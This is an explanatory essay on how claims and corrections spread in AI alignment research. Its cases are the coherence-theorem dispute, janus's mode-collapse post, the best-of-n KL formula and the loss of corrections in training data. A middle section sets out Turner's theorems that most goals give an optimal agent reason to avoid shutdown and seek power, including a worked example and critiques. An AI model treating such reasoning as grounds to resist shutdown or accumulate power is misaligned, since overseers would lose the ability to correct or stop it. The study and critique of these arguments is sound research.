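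Another objection concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A, which it could have had at the start for nothing. If it knows these offers are coming, it will take A straight away. But a real AI often won't know, so Thornley conceded that there may be some reason to expect advanced AIs to have transitive preferences. Thornley didn't make the same concession about completeness, because an agent with complete preferences can also lose out when it gets an unexpected offer.

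The most important objection for AI safety is probably that the rule makes an agent behave more and more as if it had complete preferences, because every option it turns down limits what it can choose later. Thornley agreed that after a wide enough variety of decisions, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but said this might take a very long time or never happen. How soon it would happen depends on the agent and its situation.

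Remembering every option also takes memory and computation that an AI could use for something else. One commenter suggested that agents which maximise expected utility may be a simple, natural subset of all possible agents, so a developer who tries to build the most powerful agent they can will get something close to an expected utility maximiser. Others thought an agent with incomplete preferences might need less computation, since working out a consistent value for everything takes a lot. They also suggested that an AI could acquire incomplete preferences by imitating people, or that developers could train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Both views are plausible, but neither side has a theorem to support its view.

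### The argument over the name

Much of the reaction was to Thornley's title. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong's team called it "straightforwardly wrong", arguing that the theorems are real and concern agents that are coherent in some sense. He compared it to writing a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Arrow's theorem shows that no ranked voting system can meet a certain list of fairness conditions. Habryka thought it would be useful to point out that some voting methods fall outside the theorem's assumptions, but unfair to accuse everyone who had mentioned the theorem of making an error.

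Habryka also doubted that the people Thornley quoted believed anything so strong. Katja Grace, for example, had written that incoherent agents do worse "at least in some situations, though they may not arise". Thornley answered that he was disputing this weaker claim. No cited theorem shows that every agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

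Other critics preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in some way. A commenter on the EA Forum proved such a theorem in a few lines. Suppose an agent assigns a price, positive or negative, to every switch from one possible world to another, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to go from world 3 back to world 1, because otherwise the three switches would form a money pump.

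Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but pointed out that it only rules out circles. It also assumes completeness, as the commenter acknowledged, because an agent that puts a price on every switch has no gaps in its preferences. By the end of their exchange the two agreed on the mathematics but not on whether anyone had made a serious mistake. The commenter thought that a summary in English always leaves out some of a theorem's conditions, and that the one the authors had left out didn't matter much. The commenter considered it more important to tell readers that the AI has to have goals in the first place.

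Another respondent was blunter and tried to supply the missing theorem. They argued that whenever an agent has no ranking of two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, and the agent won't object because it has no preference. This works on an indifferent agent that accepts every such swap, but an agent with a preferential gap that follows Thornley's rule would object when a swap threatened to leave it worse off.

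Yudkowsky joined in, arguing that "we care about domination, not representability at all", and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future, doesn't fit the formula, and isn't dominated. Without one, Yudkowsky suggested, Thornley could just as well cite a rock, which can't be exploited because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete, and offered the agent with the gap as the example. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do under different circumstances. The thread didn't produce an example that satisfied them both.

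Another defence is that the critics have the wrong theorem in mind. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who reviewed Yudkowsky's essay for LessWrong's annual Review, pointed out that it never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern. He thought most objectors knew only their theorem, and so complained about assumptions that the other coherence theorems don't share. This fairly answers the objection that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given, since Savage's theorem derives them. It doesn't answer the objection to completeness, which Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem also assume.

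Wentworth had come close to Thornley's objection in the 2019 post "Why Subagents?", which described agents with incomplete preferences that trade only when they strictly prefer the new option. In the example above, such an agent would keep A+ and never lose the dollar. But Thornley noted that if the agent starts with A and could get A+ by first accepting B, it will refuse B and miss out on the dollar.

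### Whether there is still pressure towards coherence

Shah raised a quite different objection from Thornley's, arguing that any behaviour can be represented as maximising expected utility. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground might value exactly that sequence of twitches above everything else. If so, we learn nothing about whether an AI is dangerous from knowing that its behaviour can be represented this way.

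Shah can be right that everything fits the formula, and Thornley can be right to describe an agent that doesn't, because they differ on what the agent's preferences are about. If preferences can be about entire histories of the world, an agent that follows Thornley's rule values the history it produces. If they are about eggs and albums, the agent has a gap in its preferences. Thornley argued that anyone who wants to predict an AI's behaviour has to choose the second kind of description, because the first can't be used to predict anything.

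*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) is the best reply to Shah. Grace accepted that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but thought it more useful to ask which behaviours become more likely. The parts of an AI that produce its choices can conflict even when an outsider could make sense of those choices. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The assistant may value that exact sequence of deals, but more likely it is wasting money by its own standards, and the AI itself, its makers or its competitors will have a reason to fix or replace it.

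This argument is about incentives and doesn't need the strong claim. Grace acknowledges not knowing how strong the incentives are, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. According to AI Impacts, such pressure has an effect only if the AI can detect its incoherence and change its preferences, the likely losses are large enough to bother with, and the AI responds to them by becoming more coherent.

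One of Grace's examples shows where Thornley's critique still applies. Grace describes a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball when the price is anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, and expects it to settle on a single price, such as twelve. But the creature's range of prices looks like a preferential gap. It could lose five blue balls by buying a red one for fifteen and selling it for ten. If it remembers that it gave up fifteen and refuses to sell for less, it loses nothing and has no reason to settle on twelve. The pressure Grace describes would then steer agents away from circular trades and waste without turning them into full expected utility maximizers.

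Wentworth returned to the subject with David Lorell in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which blocks the twitching-creature objection by restricting what an agent can value. The agent moves between states, its current state and action fully determine the next state, and only the final state has value. In this setting, some behaviour fits no interesting set of values. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. Staying in a given state is best only if no other state is worth more, so the agent can be maximising value from every starting state only if all the states are worth the same.

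Such a result refutes the idea that coherence is always an empty requirement, but it doesn't show that an agent's preferences must be complete. An agent with preferential gaps between all the states might also stay where it is, and it would lose nothing by its own standards.

### A problem on the other side

Thornley argued that an agent can avoid dominated choices without maximising expected utility. A LessWrong post from April 2026, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, shows that in Savage's original framework, an agent can maximise expected utility and still be indifferent between a dominated choice and a better one.

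Savage's axioms require infinitely many possible states of the world, and allow each single state to have probability zero even though a group of them together has a positive probability. If the states in such a group are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, an option can be improved by 1/n units of utility in each state n, which makes it better in every one of those states. The first thousand states together have probability zero, so they add nothing to the option's expected utility, and the gain in each of the rest is less than a thousandth of a unit. The expected gain is therefore no more than a thousandth. The same reasoning works for the first million states, or any other finite number, so the expected gain must be zero, and an agent that maximises expected utility will be indifferent between the two options.

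The result has limited practical relevance. It depends on assigning a probability to every conceivable set of states, and the problem disappears under the more usual rules of probability, where infinitely many zeros can't add up to something positive. The post's author agreed with a commenter about this, and doesn't claim to have found a money pump or a flaw in any actual AI. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper on the ICML conference website, makes a similar argument. Both give reason not to treat "maximises expected utility" and "avoids dominated choices" as equivalent. Peter Wakker published a closely related result in 1993, fourteen years before Omohundro's paper.

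### Whether the correction reached readers

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay had called some of the axioms unrealistic, Shah had questioned the claim's relevance to AI, and Wentworth had described agents with incomplete preferences, but Thornley seems to have been the first to say plainly that none of the cited theorems supports the claim. Economists had studied incomplete preferences since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann wrote about them, so an economist refereeing the essay would quite possibly have raised the problem early. On LessWrong, even the annual Review didn't lead to a correction. One reviewer opposed including the essay in the Review's alignment section without a significant rewrite or addition, though for reasons closer to Shah's than to Thornley's.

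Thornley's post left the criticism only loosely connected to the claim. As of August 2026, three and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky's essay still said that failing to fit the formula always corresponds to dominated strategies, and it had no note about the dispute. The essay linked to Thornley's post only in its list of more than 100 pingbacks, where the post was twelfth. The 2026 post about Savage's axioms, which had a score of only 12, was around hundredth. The AI Impacts page also still made the strong claim, and five years after publication it was still an initial version under review.

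Yudkowsky plainly doesn't accept the criticism, and nobody can expect an author to retract something they believe. But the assumptions of the cited theorems are settled, even though people still debate whether advanced AIs will have nearly complete preferences. A careful author could add "if its preferences are already complete and transitive" to the claim and still defend everything else.

LessWrong's topic page, *Coherence Arguments*, is better at showing both sides. In May 2026, it listed Yudkowsky's essay and Thornley's critique first and second, each with 158 karma, and posts by Shah, by Grace, and by Wentworth and Lorell further down. Readers who start there will see at once that there is a dispute, but they will have to read several long posts to find out what it is about, because the page is a stub with no summary.

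The criticism spread among people who follow the subject. A yearly survey of alignment research linked to it in November 2023, and the 2026 post on Savage treats it as an established part of the debate. Thornley also later proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AIs that don't resist shutdown, which would make little sense if capable agents had to have complete ones. But the criticism has spread less widely than one might hope. A later LessWrong post attacked the independence axiom and called the other three axioms, including completeness, "relatively uncontroversial". The site's moderators curated that post.

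Thornley's own post has the same problem with corrections. It still gives the original rule, without the restriction that Thornley accepted in the comments, and doesn't mention the later doubt about whether AIs will know their trades in advance. A reader has to find both in a thread of more than 130 comments. The title hasn't changed either, and people who remember only the title will believe there are no coherence theorems of any kind, which Thornley never meant to say.

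## Four more cases: two forum results, a formula and an anecdote

Yudkowsky never agreed that the essay on coherence needed correcting. Another LessWrong author, janus, accepted within two weeks that the title of a popular post was false, and corrected it about as well as the site allows. People kept repeating the claim, and later research suggests it wasn't entirely wrong.

### The wrong training method

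In November 2022 janus worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and was studying text-davinci-002, a language model that OpenAI offered to developers. The resulting post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), originally had "due to RLHF" at the end of its title. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to get high scores from the second. Mode collapse is when a model keeps giving nearly the same answer even though it could give many different ones.

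In the post, when janus asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often giving the next word a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while davinci, an older OpenAI model, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When janus rewrote part of the answer about bugs, the text usually returned to the same ending, in one case word for word. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, made little difference at 1.4 and soon produced incoherent text at 1.9.

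None of these observations depends on how OpenAI trained the model. But the title named RLHF as the cause, and on 19 November, eleven days after publication, janus announced that several credible sources had said OpenAI didn't use it for text-davinci-002. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the post with the announcement, later linked to OpenAI's description of the method, called FeedME. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, to imitate answers written by people and other models' answers that human raters had given 7 out of 7, rather than to earn a reward.

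janus couldn't remember exactly how the claim about RLHF had become "an unquestioned assumption". They had spent months telling dozens of people about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had contradicted them. They thought they might have taken this silence as confirmation, because they assumed some of these people knew how OpenAI had trained the model. The post thanks people at Anthropic and OpenAI for discussions. This is like the timelines example, where a dozen people repeated a forecast that they had all heard from the same few sources, except that here the supposed sources may have said nothing about the matter at all.

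OpenAI had published a hint in a side note on its website, which said that the models it offered to developers used a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in its RLHF paper. janus found the note only when writing the correction. Anyone could have found the error from public information, but only by reading the side note and realising that it contradicted what everybody already believed.

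The correction was much better attached to the original post. janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title, put a prominent note at the top, apologised for helping to spread misinformation, and wrote the separate post so that more people would hear about the correction. Conjecture's copy has the note too, whereas Constantin's retraction was never added to the second copy of the essay on American factories.

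The body of *Mysteries of mode collapse* is still uncorrected, though. Readers have to follow the note at the top and substitute "mystery method" wherever the post gives RLHF as the model's training method, including in a later question about why RLHF has caused the model to become so biased towards certain numbers. This is easy for someone who starts at the top, but someone who follows a quotation to the middle of the page may miss the note.

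### What readers learned

On 16 November, three days before the correction, a newsletter covering that week's forum posts linked to janus's post, so anything it said about the cause would have come from the uncorrected version. In March 2023, another researcher at Conjecture wrote in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* that the connection with RLHF "has stuck" and that several later posts assumed it.

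*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long paper about using language models safely, came out between the correction and that complaint. It describes mode collapse as a "pretty well-understood" difference between models trained with reinforcement learning and models with only their initial training. It cites janus's post but doesn't mention that the main model in the post wasn't trained with reinforcement learning. The reference list gives the post's corrected title, but the web address still ends in "due-to-rlhf".

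The change wasn't simply overlooked, since an earlier section of the paper discusses FeedME and argues that training a model on highly rated answers is probably much the same as reinforcement learning. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect RLHF to narrow a model's output. Initial training penalises a model for giving low probability to things people write, so the model has to cover a wide range. RLHF penalises it for writing things people dislike, but not for leaving out things they would have liked. So the citation is defensible, but a reader who doesn't know the post's history can't tell how much of the evidence is about RLHF.

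Commenters can correct such citations one at a time. When a forum user mentioned janus's work as evidence of how RLHF changes a model, someone pointed out that it was evidence about supervised fine-tuning. The first user replied, also correctly, that the post included examples from RLHF too. The exchange helped people who read that thread, but the next person to misuse the post would need a separate correction.

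A reviewer in LessWrong's annual Review thought the post's biggest contribution was popularising the phrase "mode collapse" for language models, and considered the exact details less important. This may explain why the correction, which concerned the cause, mattered so little to many readers. They took away a useful name and some memorable examples.

### Whether RLHF was to blame after all

The March 2023 post tested the claim on text-davinci-003, a newer model that OpenAI did train with RLHF. On janus's first random-number prompt, this model didn't collapse to 97. On another prompt, the base model, which had only the initial training, gave the least varied output. The researcher also tried janus's example of a story about a lawyer for an AI, in which the narrator kept leaving. The older davinci, which had no RLHF either, ended the story that way in six of ten attempts, so at least this example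 didn't show anything special about text-davinci-002.

But the test itself at first mistakenly treated davinci as the starting point for the two newer models. Commenters pointed out that the real starting point was code-davinci-002, which janus had already suggested in a footnote to the original post. The researcher thanked them, made code-davinci-002 the main comparison, and left visible notes where the text had changed. In one note, the researcher admits that a result was weaker than hoped. The forum worked very well here, and the whole correction took place on a single page.

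The more serious objection was to the test's measure, next-word entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options for the next word and low when it strongly favours a few. A commenter who had generated a lot of poetry found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than its predecessor, and thought entropy could miss this because a model might vary its wording and still write the same cheerful poem every time. The researcher had tried to compare whole answers, but gave up because the tool rated similar answers as very different.

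Later work supports the commenter on this point. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model through three stages of training and found that their outputs lost more variety in meaning than in wording. One version lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and the other during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

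*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's output and can widen it, depending on the model and the data. It also cites research showing that preference training reduces variety, including a study in which RLHF made summaries less diverse.

So janus's original title was wrong about text-davinci-002 but at least partly right about RLHF. RLHF may even have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", and some of those may have been trained with RLHF. A correction saying that RLHF doesn't cause mode collapse would also have been wrong. janus instead said only that some other method could cause it too.

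### Theorems about optimal policies

The second forum result is a theorem, and nobody has found a mistake in its proof. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. People concerned about AI risk had argued this informally for years, so a proof was very welcome. But it is unclear how far the result applies to the AI systems that companies train.

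Suppose an agent can either switch off or stay on, and if it stays on it can choose one of three further outcomes. If a reward function gives each of the four outcomes a different score, there are 24 ways to rank them. Switching off comes first in six of these rankings, and one of the other three outcomes comes first in the remaining 18. An agent that chooses the highest-scoring outcome will therefore stay on in three quarters of the rankings. It doesn't need a desire to survive to do this, because staying on leads to three of the four outcomes.

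Turner's theorem extends this kind of counting to much more complicated environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, summarizes the theorem as showing that most reward functions in fully observable environments have an optimal policy that seeks power. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible reward. An environment is fully observable if the agent can see everything relevant to its decision.

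The result depends on the word "optimal", but a trained system follows whatever policy training happened to produce. In the example, training might produce an agent that always presses the left-hand button, even if that button switches it off and another outcome would score higher. "Most" means most possible reward functions, and developers don't pick theirs at random. A developer who wants the agent to switch off can give that outcome the highest score.

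Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged the first limitation in the follow-up's abstract, where they wrote that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal". They therefore considered a wider range of decision-makers, including ones that choose at random and ones that learn from experience. They looked for power-seeking in retargetable systems, roughly those that someone can direct towards different outcomes by changing some input, such as the reward function. A forum commenter has argued that even this result isn't really about trained agents, because the reward function belongs to the training procedure, not to the agent it produces.

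Turner eventually went further than the abstract. In an old forum discussion, a critic had called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Turner had disagreed, arguing that researchers often use training algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy in the end, so it was worth knowing what such a policy would do. Turner later added a note to that comment saying that the critic had been right, and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made the work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems were interesting, but as results about what an agent itself values when it plans, not about the rewards its developers use to train it.

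This unusually frank admission is in brackets in an old comment thread. A journal would have had no obvious way to record it either, because the theorem is true and neither a retraction nor an erratum would fit. Readers of the 2021 paper need a link to the discussion of what the theorem implies, much like the link that readers of the coherence essay need.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, is the longer discussion. It examines several theorems published between 2015 and 2023, because people use them to argue that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power and could disempower humanity as a result. Thorstad concluded that the theorems don't establish the premise about power-seeking in the form this argument needs. The premise may still be true for other reasons, and a theorem about ideal agents may be some evidence about very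 capable ones.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people have cited the 2021 theorem as if it were about trained systems. janus's post shows how naturally this can happen. In one of its examples, a language model broke off a story to start another, and janus suggested, properly hedged, that this might be a case of power-seeking "in Turner et al's sense". But the model was a trained system, and nobody had shown that it was anywhere near optimal.

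### A formula for picking the best of n answers

The third case is a mathematical error that anyone can check with a calculator. It concerns best-of-n sampling, one of the simplest ways to get better answers from a language model. The model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Choosing answers this way changes what users see, and researchers want to know by how much. If the selected answers stay close to what the model would normally write, it probably keeps most of its other abilities, but if they move too far, they may be exploiting flaws in the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, reports this problem in models trained to summarise Reddit posts. A little training against the reward model produced summaries that people preferred, but with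 much more training the summaries got worse while the reward model kept predicting that people would like them.

The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated from the ratio of each possible answer's probability after selection to its probability before, by averaging the natural logarithm of that ratio over the answers users see. The KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. An answer that has become twice as likely contributes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

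Stiennon and colleagues gave a formula for this distance in best-of-n sampling:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is attractive because it needs only n, and no information about the model, the question or the reward. It is correct if no two answers can be the same. Each answer then has a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it beats 90% of what the model writes. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over these ranks. The best of n answers has rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so ranks near u become n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Among the winners, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of this ratio, ln n + (n − 1) ln u, averages ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

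Text doesn't meet the condition, because a language model can write exactly the same answer twice. The second copy adds nothing to the choice, but the formula counts it as a new candidate and so gives too large a distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the true distance.

### Two equally likely answers

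Their simplest example is a model that can give only two answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n sampling returns the bad answer only if all n attempts are bad. With n = 4, this happens one time in 16, so the good answer has a probability of 15/16. The true distance is

(15/16) · ln(15/8) + (1/16) · ln(1/8) = 0.589 − 0.130 = 0.46

The formula gives ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.64, which is about 40% too high. The error gets much larger as n grows, because the formula's value increases without limit while the true distance never exceeds ln 2. The distance has this bound because the good answer's probability can at most double.

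| Number of answers (n) | True distance | Old formula | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 3.62 | 0.69 |

The last column uses Beirami and colleagues' replacement formula, which depends on both n and how likely the original model was to write the selected answer. They proved that it never gives a larger figure than the old formula. They couldn't prove that its average is always at least the true distance, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests suggested that it is. The estimate can vary a lot from one selected answer to the next when a rare answer has a very high score.

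### When the old formula is close enough

The formula is accurate when the model rarely repeats an answer. Beirami and colleagues showed that its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two answers from the model are identical. Suppose that chance is one in a million, which seems high for a summary several sentences long. With n = 64, the error is then at most 0.008 nats, which is negligible compared with the 3.17 nats the formula gives.

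The formula works badly for short factual questions. When the team asked Gemma, a Google language model, for the capital of France, the formula was already far off at around 20 answers. The team chose its examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it arises in practice. Still, people commonly use best-of-n sampling on questions with short answers, and increasing n makes repeated answers more likely.

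At least some people knew about the condition. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 article by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, calls the formula exact but limits it to distributions with "no point masses". A point mass is a single outcome with a probability above zero, and every text that a language model can write is one. Beirami and colleagues describe the assumption as implicit in Hilton and Gao's derivation, but the copy of the article online in 2026 states the condition explicitly. Perhaps Beirami's team meant a slightly different assumption, or perhaps OpenAI added the condition later. OpenAI's website gives readers no easy way to check, whereas arXiv's version history would have shown any change.

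Either way, others who used the formula left out the condition. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) cites Hilton and Gao's article and calculates a distance of 3.17 nats for the best of 64 summaries. A table lists this figure beside distances that the researchers had measured by sampling 2,000 texts, and readers can't tell from the number alone that it is a theoretical maximum. For summaries, it was probably very close to the true distance. Beirami and colleagues list six works from this period that present the formula as an equality.

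### What the mistake changed

An error that always goes in the same direction is easier to deal with than one that could go either way. Researchers typically compare alignment methods by plotting how good the answers are against how far the model has moved. The formula overstates the distance for best-of-n sampling, so the method looks less efficient than it is. In the example with two answers and n = 100, the selected answer beats an ordinary one about 75% of the time, if a tie counts as half a win. The formula gives a distance of 3.62 nats, but the true distance is 0.69. A rival method that reached 75% at 1.5 nats would look more than twice as efficient as best-of-n, although it would be less than half as efficient.

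Several papers had reported that best-of-n sampling compares well with more elaborate methods. That conclusion still holds, and if anything the evidence for it is stronger than the papers claimed. Safety guarantees also hold, because a team that used the formula to show that a model hadn't moved too far was more cautious than necessary. OpenAI's article estimates that moving 10 nats with best-of-n sampling would take about 60,000 answers, and that figure is now a minimum. The results in doubt are those where another method narrowly beat best-of-n sampling, especially on short answers.

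Nobody published the correction for more than three years, although the two-answer example needs only a few lines of school mathematics. Researchers had little reason to check the formula, since it came from a respected team, had a valid derivation for the continuous case, and was almost right on the long texts that most early papers studied. In terms of the publication bias model, each successful use looked like another passed test, but nobody had tested the formula where it was likely to fail.

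The correction did unusually well once it appeared. It went online in January 2024 and was published at ICML in 2025, even though the big machine-learning conferences have no track for refutations. Its new theorems and better estimate probably helped it get accepted. A two-page note showing only that a popular formula was an upper bound might have had more trouble.

Specialists have taken up the correction. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists the formula as an upper bound and credits Beirami and colleagues, along with a 2024 paper by Youssef Mroueh that extended their result. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also uses it as a bound and cites the theorem. Both papers are theoretical, and their proofs depend on getting the direction of the inequality right. They don't show whether engineers who copied the equality into their plotting code have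 changed it.

No one appears to have recalculated the earlier comparisons. A team that kept its outputs could do this easily, since the new estimate needs only the original model's probability for each selected answer. The curves in most papers on long texts would hardly change, which is a good reason not to make recalculation a priority, but readers can't tell from the old plots which curves would change noticeably.

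### The wedding parties

After janus withdrew the claim about text-davinci-002, the post's remaining evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse was two examples from other people's work, one a set of published samples and the other an anecdote.

The samples are from the appendix of Stiennon and colleagues' paper on summaries. The team had deliberately trained a model much too hard against its reward model, and it produced nearly the same summary for every Reddit post, with invented spellings such as "postponees". The samples, which anyone can read, show mode collapse, but they are weak evidence about a model that a company would release, because this one had moved about 250 nats from its starting point. According to OpenAI's article, models typically got worse beyond about 10 nats in the settings its researchers had studied.

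janus heard the anecdote from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and introduced it with the words "something like this". Christiano's team had accidentally trained a language model too hard to produce text with a positive sentiment. The model apparently found that nothing was more positive than a wedding party, and whatever story it was given, it ended up describing one. The transition usually made sense. At least once, though, the model ended the story with a section break and began a new one about a wedding. This was the behaviour that janus compared to power-seeking.

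Christiano was in a good position to know what happened, and there is no particular reason to doubt the story. But it is a second-hand account of an accident, without the model, the prompts or any of the text. janus wrote that the weddings came up whatever the prompt, and a little later that the team had used only prompts from a collection of fiction. That limits the first claim, because a model asked for a tax calculation might have behaved quite differently. janus argued, fairly, that fiction is very general, but the team still hadn't tried other prompts. The post also doesn't explain whether the sentiment scores came from human ratings, so the example may be about reinforcement learning in general more than about human feedback.

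In the correction, janus cited the anecdote to support the statement that RLHF also seems to cause mode collapse. In the argument over the March 2023 test, the commenter who distrusted next-word entropy used it as a thought experiment, suggesting that a model whose stories all end in a wedding might still show normal entropy from one word to the next, so the test would miss the collapse completely. This is a good argument about measurement, and it would work equally well with an invented example. But nobody, including the commenter, could check whether the wedding model's entropy had actually been normal.

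An error is practically impossible to detect in a case like this, because a reader who doubts the weddings can only ask Christiano. A reader who doubted the 8% in the cheating experiment could ask for the logs, and one who doubted the best-of-n formula could try it on two answers. janus did make three predictions that another team could test: the abrupt section breaks should be more common when the opening of the story leaves no natural route to a wedding, they should increase as training continues, and other models trained too hard with RLHF should behave similarly. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never looked into the weddings.

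Even a short first-hand account from Christiano would settle the question about the prompts and give later writers something definite to cite. They no longer need the story to support the general claim, because the research on summaries mentioned in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measured the effect of RLHF directly. It found less variety both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts.

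## What language models learn from corrected and uncorrected text

*Mysteries of mode collapse* opens with janus's correction, so readers see it first. But a language model may learn from a copy of the post made before janus added it, from a passage in the middle that still gives the wrong training method, or from other pages that repeat the error.

Nobody seems to have tested what models learn from corrected alignment posts. The closest evidence comes from European law, Internet standards and retracted papers, where an official notice settles which version is right.

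### How a correction gets lost before training

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and each step in collecting and processing it can separate a claim from its correction. A crawler, a program that visits pages by following links, saves each page as it stands on the day of the visit. Dataset developers then extract the readable text, discard low-quality pages and remove near-duplicates.

Suppose a crawler saves the cheating post in March, and the author changes 8% to 31% in April. A dataset made from the March crawl will have only the 8% figure. A dataset made from several crawls could have both versions, but they differ by only a few words, so the software that removes near-duplicates may keep just one, and not necessarily the corrected one.

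If the student's critique is a separate post, it may not reach the dataset. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three widely used text extractors on the same web pages and applied the same filters to the results. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. Models trained on the three versions did about equally well on standard language tests, so a developer would have little reason to notice which pages were missing. The last filter kept roughly the top 11% of pages by estimated quality, and a short bug report might not rank that high.

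Comments are at particular risk of being removed. One of the extractors, jusText, splits a page into blocks and decides which to keep partly by their length and how much of their text is links, so it could easily drop a two-sentence comment about a bug. It also generally drops tables, so it would usually lose a correction that consists of a new table of results. Trafilatura, another of the three, keeps comments by default, but users can turn this off. Li and colleagues didn't check what happened to forum comments under any of the three.

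Even a page that is kept whole may be split up before a model is trained on it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models mostly on stretches of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 1,500 words. At that length, a note at the top of a long post withdrawing a claim near the end would be in a different stretch from the claim, and nothing in the claim's stretch would mark it as withdrawn.

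Correcting the original also does not change other copies. A crawler can find the uncorrected copy of Constantin's essay on American factories as easily as the retraction.

### What collections of alignment research keep

The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* is a public collection of 14,271 documents that volunteers at AI Safety Info maintain. It covers the Alignment Forum, selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum, relevant arXiv papers, and several dozen other sources. It has fields for a post's karma and number of comments, but not for the text of the comments. A model could learn from the entry for the cheating post that it received 40 comments, but not that a commenter reported the bug.

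The dataset also has no field for whether an author has corrected or withdrawn a work. It has one for an author's comment, which is probably the arXiv field where authors can explain a revision. Under the LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, someone working on the dataset's code described collecting the comments as a major task still to do.

A dataset without comments leaves out most of the text on LessWrong. In May 2026 the site had about 46,000 posts, averaging 1,324 words, and 906,000 comments, averaging 106. That is about 61 million words of posts and 96 million words of comments. Other public copies of the site, which anyone can train on, include comments and mark the ones their authors retracted, a little over 1% of the total.

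Large AI companies mostly don't publish their training data, so it is unclear whether any of them uses these collections. Nobody seems to have counted how many forum comments remain in the big web datasets, either.

### Official corrections in public datasets

Official corrections are much easier to track than comments, because each has a date and names the text it corrects. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, by Sébastien Gracia, searched four public datasets for three kinds: corrigenda to European Union laws, errata that the editor of the Internet's technical standards had verified, and retractions of scientific papers.

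| Corrections searched for | Dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,082 corrections to EU laws | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 1,989 (95.5%) still in the erroneous form |
| 1,764 corrections to EU laws | FineWeb-2, Italian and French web pages | At least 124 errors (7.0%) copied |
| 2,321 errata to Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, English web pages | At least 60 errors (2.6%) copied |
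| 38,422 retracted papers | peS2o, scientific papers | About 12,200 present, 79% with no mention of the retraction |

The 95.5% is less surprising given how the EU publishes corrections. When it corrects an error in a law, it leaves the original publication unchanged, publishes a separate corrigendum stating what the text should have been, and issues consolidated versions that include the change. EurlexResources contains laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the 337,204 documents checked for them. The figure leaves out about 30% of the corrections to laws in the dataset, because the search couldn't distinguish the erroneous wording from the corrected wording.

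In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 mattered because they changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, leaves 20. For example, the French text of one directive required people to keep certain records for at least one year, and the corrected text requires at least two.

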